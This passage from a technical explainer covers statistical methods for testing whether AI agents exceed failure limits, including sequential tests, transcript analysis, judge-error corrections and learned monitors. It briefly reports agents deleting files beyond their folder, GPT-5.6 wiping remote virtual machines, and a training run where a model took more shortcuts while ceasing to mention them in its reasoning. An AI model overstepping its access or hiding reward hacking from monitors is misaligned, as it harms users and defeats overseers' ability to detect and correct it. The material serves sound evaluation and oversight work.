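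so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the stake shrinks on average. In a game like this, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. This is Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states for the general case, with a boundary c and a probability of at most 1/c. A tester who declares a violation only when the stake reaches 20 therefore has a false alarm probability of at most 5%.

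The stake is the same likelihood ratio as in Wald's test of 1% against 2%. Raising the upper boundary from 19 to 20 keeps the guarantee even if the tester ignores the lower boundary, stops early or resumes the next day. However, showing a violation then takes more evidence. After 100 runs, the stake reaches 20 only if there have been at least six failures, while a plan fixed at 100 runs requires four.

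The size of the bet affects how soon the test can finish but not whether it is valid. If the tester bet on a failure rate of 5% instead of 2%, three failures would be enough with at most 44 clean runs, but each clean run would reduce the stake by more. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a measured false alarm rate of at most 4.71% for every bet size it allowed. The tester can change the bet between runs, as long as they set it before seeing the next result.

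Zhou and colleagues also let the tester change the inputs. They test the claim that a system performs well enough on every group of inputs above a certain size, which is close to requiring a violation rate of "at most θ on every input". If the claim is true, no choice of inputs makes the bet favorable to the tester. The operator of the coding agent could use this method to investigate disk-space requests, where the violation rate in the earlier example was 20%. With a bet on 20% against 1%, each failure multiplies the stake by 20 and each clean run multiplies it by 0.81, so two failures are enough to reject the 1% rate if there are at most 14 clean runs.

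Zhou and colleagues tried this on a language-model pipeline that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The requirement was at least 83% agreement in every group that made up 5% or more of the inputs. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to pick notes from those with low agreement. In a separate experiment with simulated faults, an auditor that was given the fault's location needed only 15 to 25 observations.

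Such small numbers are possible because the failures were frequent and the gap was wide. Showing that an agent slightly exceeds a 1% limit would take larger numbers. Passing such an audit is also weak evidence that the system complies. In the same simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weakness, because they rarely sampled the cases where it appeared.

### Sequential tests of language-model systems

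Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* applies Wald's test to agents and returns one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. Bhardwaj estimates that a fixed plan of 100 runs for each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check, at $5 to $15 for a complex run. The paper's experiments cost much less, at $227 for 7,605 runs across five models. Bhardwaj reports that Wald's test reduced the number of runs by 78%.

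A worked example in the paper is less reliable. It tests a required pass rate of 90% against 80%, with α = 5% and β = 10%. It compares 109 runs under a fixed plan with an average of 52 for a good agent and 34 for a bad one. The paper's formula gives about 54 in both cases, so the saving is about half for either agent.

Testing many scenarios also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 50 independent scenarios and a 5% false alarm probability in each, a fully compliant agent has a 92% chance of failing at least one. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each scenario so that the chance of any false alarm across the whole suite stays within 5%.

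A test can also raise too many false alarms when its threshold is an estimate. *Many Steps into One* (2026) considers an agent that replaces several steps of reasoning with one remembered step. The replacement is worthwhile only if it is reliable enough compared with the agent's normal accuracy, which the tester has to estimate from live runs. Treating that estimate as exact in Wald's test raises the false alarm probability from the intended 5% to 34% when the estimate comes from 20 live runs, 25% with 100 and 8% with 1,000. An operator can avoid this problem by setting a fixed limit, such as 1%, but a requirement that an agent fail "no more often than the previous version" needs a test that allows for uncertainty about the previous version too.

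Comparisons between actions or versions generally need more runs than people make. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) studies how agents recover from failures and tries to certify which of several actions works best. When the best action led by 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action were enough to certify it in 97.9% of cases. When it led by six points, 512 runs per action were enough in less than 0.1% of cases. The method needs this many runs partly because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, the general form of Okamoto's bound, which assumes the results vary as much as possible.

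*E-valuator* (2025) is a sequential test that follows a single run step by step and checks whether it is heading for a wrong result. A false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. The test could help an operator interrupt a dangerous run, but an alarm doesn't show how often the agent violates a requirement. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates that rate, with intervals that keep their coverage when the tester stops at a chosen precision. It also selects which test items are worth judging, which reduces the cost of labels.

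Running the system can take a long time when it calls a language model. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) applied statistical model checking to a well-known simulation of segregation, in which simulated residents move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. In one version, a language model decided which neighbours were similar to a single resident, while the other residents followed the usual rule. Both versions needed 20 runs to estimate the share of satisfied residents with a 95% interval at most 0.1 wide. The 20 runs took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it, because each run called the model 61 times at about 7.3 seconds a call.

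Twenty runs were enough because the share of satisfied residents hardly varied from run to run. The interval's actual coverage may be slightly below 95%, since Budde and colleagues list the tool as one that stops when the interval looks narrow enough. A test for rare failures needs far more runs. In the 0.5% against 2% example, Wald's test requires 194 runs without a failure to declare compliance, which would take about 24 hours at the same speed.

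## Evidence from transcripts that were already recorded

A tester who can start new runs can keep going until the evidence is strong enough. An investigator who wants to know how a coding agent behaved last month has only last month's transcripts, because the agent may have a new prompt or model by now. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, devised a test for this situation, where the analyst can watch a deployed system but can't control it. Younes revised the method a year later in *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems*.

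### The verdict with the lower p-value

The analyst counts the failing runs and works out a p-value for each of the two possible verdicts. The p-value (which is unrelated to the violation rate p) is the probability of results at least as favourable to the verdict as the recorded ones, if the verdict were wrong. The calculation uses a violation rate exactly at the threshold, where a wrong verdict most easily looks right. Younes accepts the verdict with the lower p-value and reports that value with it. For 100 transcripts of the coding agent and a limit of 1%, the rule gives:

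| Failing runs in 100 | p-value for "violates" | p-value for "complies" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 | Complies |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.74 | Violates |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.92 | Violates |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.997 | Violates |

One failing run in 100 is exactly the permitted rate, yet the verdict is "violates". That verdict is weak evidence of a violation, because an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 63% chance of at least one failing run in 100 (the p-value). Four failing runs in 100 are much stronger evidence.

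Younes gives the example of a system that must switch from one state to another within 100 time units in at least 90% of runs. Its true rate is 63%, but the analyst doesn't know that. The system switches in time in 63 of 100 recorded runs. If the true rate were 90%, the probability of 63 or fewer successes would be about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so the analyst can conclude with great confidence that the system violates the requirement.

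Sen and colleagues compare the observed share of successes with the threshold, which occasionally selects the verdict with the higher p-value. If a requirement demands at least 1% successes and the records contain five in 501 runs, they reject it with a p-value of 0.614, while Younes's correction accepts it with 0.562. Both p-values are too high to be convincing, so the correction matters less than Younes's warning about what a p-value means. Part of Sen and colleagues' method treats the p-value as a limit on how often the test accepts a false verdict, but no such limit exists here because nobody chose the number of runs to achieve one.

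More transcripts don't guarantee a lower p-value. Younes reports that Sen and colleagues picked the sample sizes in their experiments by hand, after trying some out. An investigator who requests another month of logs whenever the p-value is too high raises the false alarm rate, just like a tester who stops as soon as the results suggest a violation.

The two methods also differ when an analyst finds that the same transcripts violate two requirements. To conclude that the system fails at least one of them, Sen and colleagues add the two p-values, while Younes uses the lower one. The lower p-value is a valid upper bound on the probability of getting two results that bad together. But someone who checks 50 requirements and reports only the worst result still has to correct for the other 49.

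### Runs with no recorded end

Suppose every record in Younes's example stops before time 50. By then, 39 of the 100 runs have switched, and the other 61 could still switch in time. If the analyst drops those 61, all 39 remaining runs are successes, and the p-value for compliance is 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016. This looks like good evidence that the system meets a requirement it badly violates. The sample is biased because a failure takes the full 100 time units to establish, so records that stop before time 50 can only show successes.

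Younes instead keeps all 100 runs and considers both extremes, 39 successes and 100 successes. The p-value for compliance could therefore be anything from 0.00003 to almost 1, and the p-value for a violation anything from practically 0 to 1. These ranges are too wide to support either conclusion. Even then, Younes prefers to return a verdict with its range of p-values, but also allows the analyst to give none. Sen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every record is long enough to judge.

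For a limit on deletions, dropping unfinished runs creates the opposite bias, because a deletion is visible as soon as it happens but a run counts as clean only once it has ended. Suppose the investigator has 1,000 transcripts. Nine show a forbidden deletion, 441 are clean to the end, and 550 break off without a deletion. Dropping the 550 leaves nine failures in 450 runs, which is 2%, with a p-value of about 0.04 for a violation of the 1% limit. Keeping them gives anywhere from nine to 559 failures in 1,000, so the p-value could be as high as 0.67. If 20 transcripts showed a deletion, the p-value would be at most 0.003 however the unfinished runs would have ended, so there would still be evidence of a violation.

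Agent runs often end in a time-out, a crash or a full context window (the limit on how much text the model can take in). How to count them depends on the requirement and on whether the agent stopped or only the recording did:

| What happened, with no deletion on record | "At most 1% of runs delete files outside the folder" | "At least 99% of runs finish cleanly" |
|---|---|---|
| A time limit stopped the agent | Clean | Failed |
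| The agent crashed | Clean, unless a command it had started kept running | Failed |
| The context filled up and the agent stopped | Clean | Failed |
| The context filled up and the agent continued in a new transcript | Undetermined until someone finds that transcript | Undetermined until someone finds that transcript |
| The recording stopped but the agent kept working | Undetermined | Undetermined |

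A failure can also destroy its own record. An agent that wipes the home directory may wipe its own log, which would make failing runs more likely than others to have incomplete or missing transcripts. The investigator should compare the number of transcripts with an independent count of the runs, such as billing records, and treat any run without a transcript as undetermined.

### What a fitted Markov chain adds

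With stronger assumptions, an analyst can learn more from unfinished runs by fitting a Markov chain to them. The analyst sorts the steps into states, counts how often each state follows each other state, and converts the counts into transition probabilities. The equations for a chain with known transition probabilities then give the failure probability.

In Younes's example, 61% of runs haven't switched by time 50. If those runs are as likely to switch in the second half as all runs were in the first, 61% of them still won't have switched by time 100, which is 37% of all runs. The success rate is then about 63%, far below the required 90%, so under this assumption the same incomplete records show that the system violates the requirement. The assumption is true of this system, which Younes defined as a Markov chain. It would be false for a coding agent that does risky cleanup, such as deletions,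 at the end of a task. Transcripts that break off early would contain few deletions, and a chain fitted to them would predict equally few for the rest of the run.

When all the transcripts are complete, the fitted chain adds no evidence about the overall violation rate. Suppose 100 transcripts contain 1,000 steps from the state Working, of which 900 lead back to Working, 98 to Finished and two to Deleted. Dividing these counts by 1,000 gives the three-state chain from the first section, with its violation rate of 2%. The analyst could get the same rate by counting the two failing runs among the 100. The two rates agree for any choice of states, as long as the step probabilities are plain frequencies and runs end when they fail, because the fitted chain reproduces how often the recorded runs moved from each state to the next, and so the same share of its runs fail.

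A set of paths therefore proves less about the agent when the chain is fitted than when it is known. In the known chain, the seven most likely failing paths had a total probability of 1.04%, which proved that the chain exceeded the 1% limit. The same seven paths in the fitted chain prove only that the fitted chain exceeds the limit. The evidence about the agent is still two failures in 100 runs, with a p-value of 0.26. However, the paths can help an engineer see how the agent fails.

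Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, compared learning a model with plain statistical model checking. They found that learning might be less effective given the same amount of time. They still consider it useful when nobody can write a model by hand, or when a requirement has no time limit and finite runs can't show whether it holds.

A common adjustment called Laplace smoothing can produce a violation even from transcripts that contain no failures. It adds one to the count of every possible step, so that a step no run took doesn't get a probability of zero. With 50 complete transcripts and no deletions, the three-state chain would have 51 exits to Finished and one to Deleted. Its violation rate would be 1/52, or 1.9%, which is above the 1% limit.

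### Choosing the states

The choice of states does affect other results, such as the probability of failure within 50 steps or after a particular error. Suppose the agent enters a clean-up phase in two kinds of run. In the first, it removes a temporary folder it made itself and never makes a forbidden deletion, while in the second, it frees disk space for the user and sometimes does. If the analyst puts both clean-up phases into one state, the chain contains a path from making a temporary folder to a forbidden deletion, even though no run followed that path.

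Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, propose looking for such paths. When a counterexample contains a step that no recorded run supports, their method would split the state where the path first departs from the records, but they leave that refinement to future work. In a trial on artificial records of file operations, their program detected the planted anomalies but also raised many false alarms, which they attribute to states that were too broad. A path missing from the records isn't always an error, because a small set of transcripts will lack most of the long paths the agent could take.

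*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label each step and a learning algorithm to merge two histories into one state if similar things happen after them. Two steps with the same label can therefore become different states. The paper applies this method to an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines. In the model learned for one machine, every path ends in a successful break-in. This is weak evidence that the agent always succeeds there, since an agent that failed 5% of the time would still have a 36% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs.

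Small samples also make it harder to distinguish states. In the version of the merging test that Wang and colleagues describe, the fewer runs that have passed through two histories, the more those histories can differ and still be merged. Merging too many histories produces false counterexamples, while merging too few gives a chain that hardly generalises beyond the recorded runs.

Sen and colleagues make a similar assumption without fitting a chain. To find out what happens after a given state, they take every run that passes through it and treat the rest of each run as a fresh sample. Younes points out that this is valid only if the system is a Markov chain. For the coding agent, this would mean that its behaviour after a "permission denied" error doesn't depend on what the user asked for.

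### Testing the fit

An analyst can check whether the transcripts are compatible with the assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a procedure that groups an agent's steps into states by features such as the tool used or the error code returned, estimates the step probabilities with Laplace smoothing, and applies two tests:

- The first compares the chain with one in which the next step depends on the last two states instead of one. It uses the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.
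- The second is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. Here they are the number of steps that successful runs took and the number that the chain predicts.

If the chain fails either test, the analyst should choose new states, split the transcripts or use a richer model. If it passes, the procedure also gives an uncertainty interval for each step probability. Runs with no recorded end contribute only their recorded steps.

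The researchers tried both tests on 15 sets of artificial runs in which the next step depended on the last two states. The first test rejected all 15, and the second rejected none. In their main experiment, they generated 400 runs from each of seven known chains, with noise in the features and about 5% of the runs cut short. They fitted a chain to half of each set and compared it with the other half. All seven chains passed. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 5.3 percentage points.

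An error of that size would be too large for testing a 1% limit. The second test also uses only successful runs, so a chain could pass it and still have the wrong failure rate. More importantly, the artificial runs came from Markov chains, so the experiment doesn't show whether transcripts of real agents would pass. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that the public benchmarks they considered lacked the step-by-step data they needed.

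They also derive chains from published summaries of real agent systems, and the results depend heavily on the details. For ReAct, a design that alternates reasoning with tool use, one table lists six states whose exit probabilities imply that between 29% and 51% of runs succeed. Another table gives a success rate of 5.8% for a chain with nine states.

### Learned chains as monitors

Some researchers use fitted models to predict failures while an agent is running. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates a Markov decision process after each of the agent's actions and uses the model checker Storm to recompute the probability of success or failure. The demonstration uses an agent that repairs software bugs, with states the developer defines by hand, and includes no measurements of accuracy. Koohestani notes that this kind of monitoring can't prove anything about paths that no run has taken.

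AgentGuard and TriCEGAR both leave the choice of tool open, as if a scheduler made it. The highest failure probability in such a model therefore comes from the worst possible way of choosing tools, which may be very different from the agent's. The lowest failure probability is more informative, because if it exceeds 1%, the fitted model violates a 1% limit however the agent chooses.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns a Markov chain from 30 runs of each task or scenario and intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a set level. On simulated household tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs without the monitor. When the monitor warned the agent at a level of 0.9, unsafe runs fell to 14.1%, but task completion also fell, from 59.4% to 47.7%. When it stopped the agent instead, 2.6% of runs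 were unsafe and the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite this result with warnings in their survey. They give the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the survey's nine main claims, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

A monitor can be useful without giving accurate probabilities, but evidence of a violation needs them. According to Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, the household tasks would take between 530 and 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. For simulated driving, a weaker guarantee would take between 185 and 1,016 runs. The lowest figure, 185, is the number of runs that Okamoto's bound requires for simply counting failures. With only 30 runs, an agent that fails 2% of the time has a 55% chance of not failing at all, so the chain might be built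 from runs that include no failures. The researchers also say that the guarantees don't cover errors from a poor choice of states.

A monitor's alarm in the logs doesn't show that the run failed. In driving scenarios that ended safely, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but it raised them in 75% of cases at 0.5 and in all cases at 0.7. These alarms don't show that the predictions were wrong either, because a run with a 60% chance of staying safe will usually stay safe.

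### Which inputs and versions the logs cover

Younes's method requires runs that are representative of the system's behaviour, and no calculation on the transcripts can establish that they are. Logs contain the requests users happened to make during recording. If the requirement concerns a different mix of requests, the analyst can reweight the results by request type, provided the logs record it.

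Suppose 1,000 complete transcripts contain one deletion in 900 bug fixes, one in 90 software upgrades and two in 10 requests to free disk space. The overall rate is 0.4%. If the requirement assumes 86% bug fixes, 9% upgrades and 5% disk-space requests, the reweighted rate is about 1.2%, which is over the limit. But most of that figure comes from the two deletions in 10 disk-space requests, for which the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 2.5% to 56%. Reweighting corrects the mix of requests, but the estimate is still imprecise because there are so few transcripts of the riskiest kind. Even if the other two rates are exactly right, the reweighted rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%.

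Artificial inputs have the same problem. ProbGuard's learning procedure draws inputs uniformly by default, so a failure rate from the resulting chain applies to that mix and may not apply to users' actual requests. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol used the company's internal coding tasks, which may differ from its customers' requests. Selection can also happen after the runs, for example if a company keeps only the transcripts that users complained about ("What a single failure shows").

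The logs may also cover more than one version of the agent. Koohestani and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can change with its prompts, tools or environment. Suppose an update arrived partway through the month, with 18 failures in 300 runs before it and two in 700 runs after it. The combined 20 failures in 1,000 runs give a p-value of about 0.003 for a violation of the 1% limit, but the verdict for the updated agent alone is "complies", with a p-value of about 0.03. The combined figure correctly describes the month, but it would be misleading as evidence against the updated agent.

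Safeguards are part of the configuration too. If users had to approve each deletion when the transcripts were recorded, some runs contain no violation only because a user refused a deletion. Those transcripts are evidence about the agent and its users together. If the operator then lets the agent delete files without approval, the transcripts can't be used to reliably estimate how often it will delete the wrong ones.

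## Errors in judging runs and dependence between them

A coding agent that deletes files outside its folder in 0.2% of runs meets a 1% limit, but a fairly good judge can make it appear to exceed that limit. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs and misses 10% of failing ones. In 10,000 runs, it flags about 18 of the roughly 20 failing runs and about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. The flagged rate is therefore 1.18%, although about 85% of the flags are wrong.

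Running the agent more times doesn't correct for mistaken flags. If a compliant agent receives 118 flags in 10,000 runs, a test for a violation that treats every flag as correct gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the same agent receives 1,178 flags in 100,000 runs, the p-value falls below one in ten million.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Write a for the judge's false-flag rate, b for its miss rate and r for the share of runs it flags. Flags come from failing runs that the judge catches and harmless runs that it gets wrong, so

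r = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

Solving for p gives

p = (r − a) / (1 − a − b),

which for the agent is (0.01178 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.002, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same equation to move the threshold instead. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of runs would have a flagged rate of 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.01, or 1.89%, so that is the figure to compare with 1.18%.

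The correction needs a and b, which the operator has to estimate from runs that people have checked. Suppose people confirm that 200 runs were harmless, and the judge had flagged two of them. The estimate of a is 1%, which gives the corrected violation rate of 0.2%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for a is 0.12% to 3.6%. At the low end of that interval, the corrected rate is about 1.2%, which is over the limit. At the high end, the formula gives a negative number, so the flags could all be false. A report that gives only the 0.2% leaves out this uncertainty.

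Feng and colleagues carry it through by adding up three sources of variance at the threshold:

θ′(1 − θ′)/n + θ²b(1 − b)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/m₀

Here θ′ is the converted threshold (1.89%), n is the number of runs the judge has labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failing and harmless runs that people have checked. With 10,000 judged runs, 20 checked failures and 200 checked harmless runs, the flagged rate would have to be below about 0.7% to show compliance at the 5% level, or above about 3.1% to show a violation. The observed rate of 1.18% lies between these limits, so it shows neither. If the operator knew the judge's error rates exactly, any flagged rate below 1.67% would show compliance.

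About 95% of the variance in this example comes from the 200 harmless runs, so judging another million runs would hardly help. Checking about 600 harmless runs instead of 200 would be just enough. These figures are approximate because the method relies on a normal distribution, and Feng and colleagues warn that this may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

When the judge flags few runs, it's often easier for a person to read them all. In the example, someone would read 118 transcripts and confirm 18 failures. If the judge had flagged more runs and the person had confirmed 130 failures, that would be good evidence of a violation whatever the judge's miss rate, because missed failures could only add to the total. To show compliance, the person would also have to check a sample of the unflagged runs.

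### When only limits on the judge's errors are known

Younes and Simmons faced this problem with requirements that contain one probability inside another. For example, whether a run succeeds may depend on whether a system in a given state has at least a 70% chance of recharging within nine time units. A tester has to check this by further sampling, so the verdict on the run is sometimes wrong. Younes and Simmons assume that the tester knows only upper limits on the two error rates. Their modified version of Wald's test stops only when the evidence would justify its conclusion for every error rate within those limits.

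Younes's slides, *Acceptance Sampling and its Use in Probabilistic Verification*, give a simpler version that narrows the indifference region. In their example, the test has to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 30%, and the observer misjudges up to 10% of successes and up to 10% of failures. A system at 50% may appear to succeed as little as 45% of the time, and one at 30% as much as 37%, which shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to eight. By Wald's approximate formula, the average number of runs at the hardest success rate rises from about 18 to about 118.

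Judge errors increase the number of runs needed much more when failures are rare. In the earlier test of the coding agent, the complying rate was 0.5% and the violating rate was 2%. If the judge flags at most 1% of harmless runs and misses at most 10% of failures, an agent at the complying rate could be flagged in up to 1.5% of runs, and one at the violating rate in as few as 1.8%. Wald's test needs about 9,000 runs on average to tell these two rates apart when the flagged rate is 1.8%, compared with 206 for an agent at 2% and a perfect judge.

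Most of the extra runs are needed because the operator doesn't know the judge's exact error rates. If the operator knew they were exactly 1% and 10%, about 540 runs would be enough. But if the false-flag rate might be higher than 1.3%, the two ranges of flagged rates overlap, and no number of runs can guarantee the right verdict.

### How language-model judges compare with people

*SARSteer* (2025) presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests. It compares its language-model judge of harmful answers with people who labelled 500 responses without knowing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 90.8% of the responses and missed only three of the 186 they considered unsafe (1.6%). But it flagged 43 of the 314 they considered safe, a false-flag rate of 13.7%, when 1% would be good for such a judge. It often flagged harmless responses because of their topic.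 With this judge, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would appear to give one about 14% of the time.

The paper concludes that its reported rates of harmful answers are upper limits on the true rates. By the correction formula, this holds as long as the true rate is below about 89%, because the judge's false flags then outnumber its misses. Above that rate, the judge would report too few failures.

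Judges agree with people less often on difficult cases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports an audit of 240 responses in which two of the researchers labelled each response separately and then settled their disagreements. They found only 132 clear enough to count as either safe or harmful. GPT-4o agreed with the human label on 103 of these (78%) and Llama-Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, on 102 (77%). Agreement on ordinary responses is probably higher, because the audit deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed. Correcting for judge error would not resolve the other 108 responses, because it cannot settle what the requirement forbids.

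Judges can also fail when someone is attacking the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on responses to adversarial prompts, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples for each combination of model and attack. Many judges did little better than guessing on responses from some models. Changing the score at which a judge flags a response didn't solve the problem. For a judge that guesses, a + b = 1, so its flags contain no information about p and the correction divides by zero.

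The correction works with a better judge and enough human labels. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 checked by people. Intervals computed from the raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

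They also tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. They estimated the win rates of six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on 10% of the comparisons for calibration. The corrected 95% intervals covered the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide to test a 1% limit. For all seven judges they examined on this benchmark, the human votes alone would have given a more precise estimate.

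When failures are rare, a judge must be even more accurate to be worth using this way. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected test beats one based only on the human labels. The coding agent's judge, with its 1% false-flag rate and 10% miss rate, doesn't meet it. If people check the same number of randomly chosen runs either way, the corrected estimate has more than six times the variance of one based on just counting the failures they find. The judge is more useful for choosing which transcripts people should read.

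### Error rates borrowed from another system

Checking runs by hand takes a lot of work, so an operator may want to reuse the judge's error rates when the agent is updated. Suppose the new version still makes forbidden deletions in 0.2% of runs but deletes its own temporary files more often, so the judge now flags 3% of harmless runs. The share of all runs flagged rises to 3.2%. Correcting it with the old false-flag rate of 1% gives an estimated violation rate of 2.4%, so the compliant agent again appears to break the limit.

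Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much such error rates can differ. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions, and two larger models judged their answers. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses:

| Subject | Judge | Quality on Gemma's answers | Quality on Qwen's answers |
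|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, using the same judge error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. The correction divides by the judge's quality, so when that quality is low, a small mistake in the error rates causes a large error in the corrected result. This matters most for a requirement such as "fails no more often than the previous version", because the judge's error rates may differ between the two systems being compared.

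Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the flagged rate and adds the average difference between people's labels and the judge's on the checked runs. Fiedler found it more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was weak. However, Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the share of failures among the checked runs differs from the share in the test. The shares would differ if the operator had collected extra failing runs to measure the judge's miss rate, and it is hard to avoid collecting extra when only one run in 500 fails. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the judge is as likely to flag a collected failure as an ordinary one.

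### Judges that see only part of a run

Some failures don't show up in what the judge sees. A script that compares a computer's disk before and after a run will catch deleted local files, but it would have missed the three remote virtual machines that GPT-5.6 wiped at OpenAI. A judge that reads the model's reasoning may notice more. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that in coding tasks such a judge can be far more effective than one that sees only actions and outputs. But this kind of judge depends on the model writing down what it is doing.

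Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

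*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often, while features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. These figures come from a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

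If shortcuts rose by 26% along with those features, a judge that counts only the shortcuts a model mentions would have reported a 10% drop. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would have been 126 at the end, but the number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Correcting for the miss rate measured at the start wouldn't have helped, because that rate had more than tripled. To find the new rate, someone has to check the solutions directly, or other evidence that the model can't leave out.

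### Runs that tend to fail together

Even with a perfect judge, a compliant agent can appear to violate its limit if the tester treats related runs as independent. Suppose the tester draws 100 prompts at random from users' requests and runs the agent ten times on each. If some prompts are much riskier than others, a violation on one run makes violations on the other nine more likely. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this tendency. It is 0 if every prompt has the same violation rate and 1 if each prompt either always leads to a violation or never does.

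Let σ² be the variance of a single run's result and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. The total of ten independent runs has variance 10σ². When the runs share a prompt, each of the 90 ordered pairs of different runs adds ρσ², so the variance is 10σ²(1 + 9ρ). In general, m runs per prompt multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten runs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs give about as much information on the average violation rate as 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182 independent runs.

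A correlation that high is plausible when failures are rare. An agent that fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the others has an average failure rate of exactly 1% and a ρ of 0.49. If 1,000 runs are independent, declaring a violation of the 1% limit at 16 or more failures has a false alarm probability of 4.8%. With 100 prompts and ten runs on each, this agent has a 21% chance of reaching 16 failures, because a sample with three or four prompts it can fail on is usually enough.

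Repeating the same prompts more often would barely help. If the correlation ρ between runs of the same prompt is 0.5, 100 prompts can't provide more information than 200 independent runs, however many times the tester repeats each prompt. Running the agent once on each of 1,000 prompts gives 1,000 independent results and takes the same number of runs as repeating 100 prompts ten times each.

The right unit depends on what the requirement covers:

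| What the requirement limits | What to count as independent |
|---|---|
| The average rate over a distribution of inputs | Prompts drawn from that distribution |
| The rate on one named input | Runs on that input |
| The average rate over a fixed list of prompts | Runs, analysed separately for each prompt |

When the list of prompts is fixed, differences between prompts no longer add uncertainty, because the list contains every prompt that matters. In the example, 1,000 runs spread evenly over the list would give about as much precision as 2,000 runs on prompts drawn at random.

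When prompts are the unit, a tester can compute an interval with the bootstrap, as Fiedler does for exam questions. The tester draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping all ten runs of each prompt together, and recomputes the failure rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the rate depends on which prompts were in the sample. If only two or three prompts ever produce a failure, that is too few for the bootstrap to be reliable, and it is safer to use the exact binomial test on one run from each prompt.

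The judge's errors also cluster by prompt. If it mistakes the removal of a temporary folder for a forbidden deletion, it will probably do so in all ten runs of the same prompt. People would therefore learn less about the judge's false-flag rate from checking 200 harmless runs of 20 prompts than from checking one harmless run of each of 200 prompts.

### Shared machines, updates and servers

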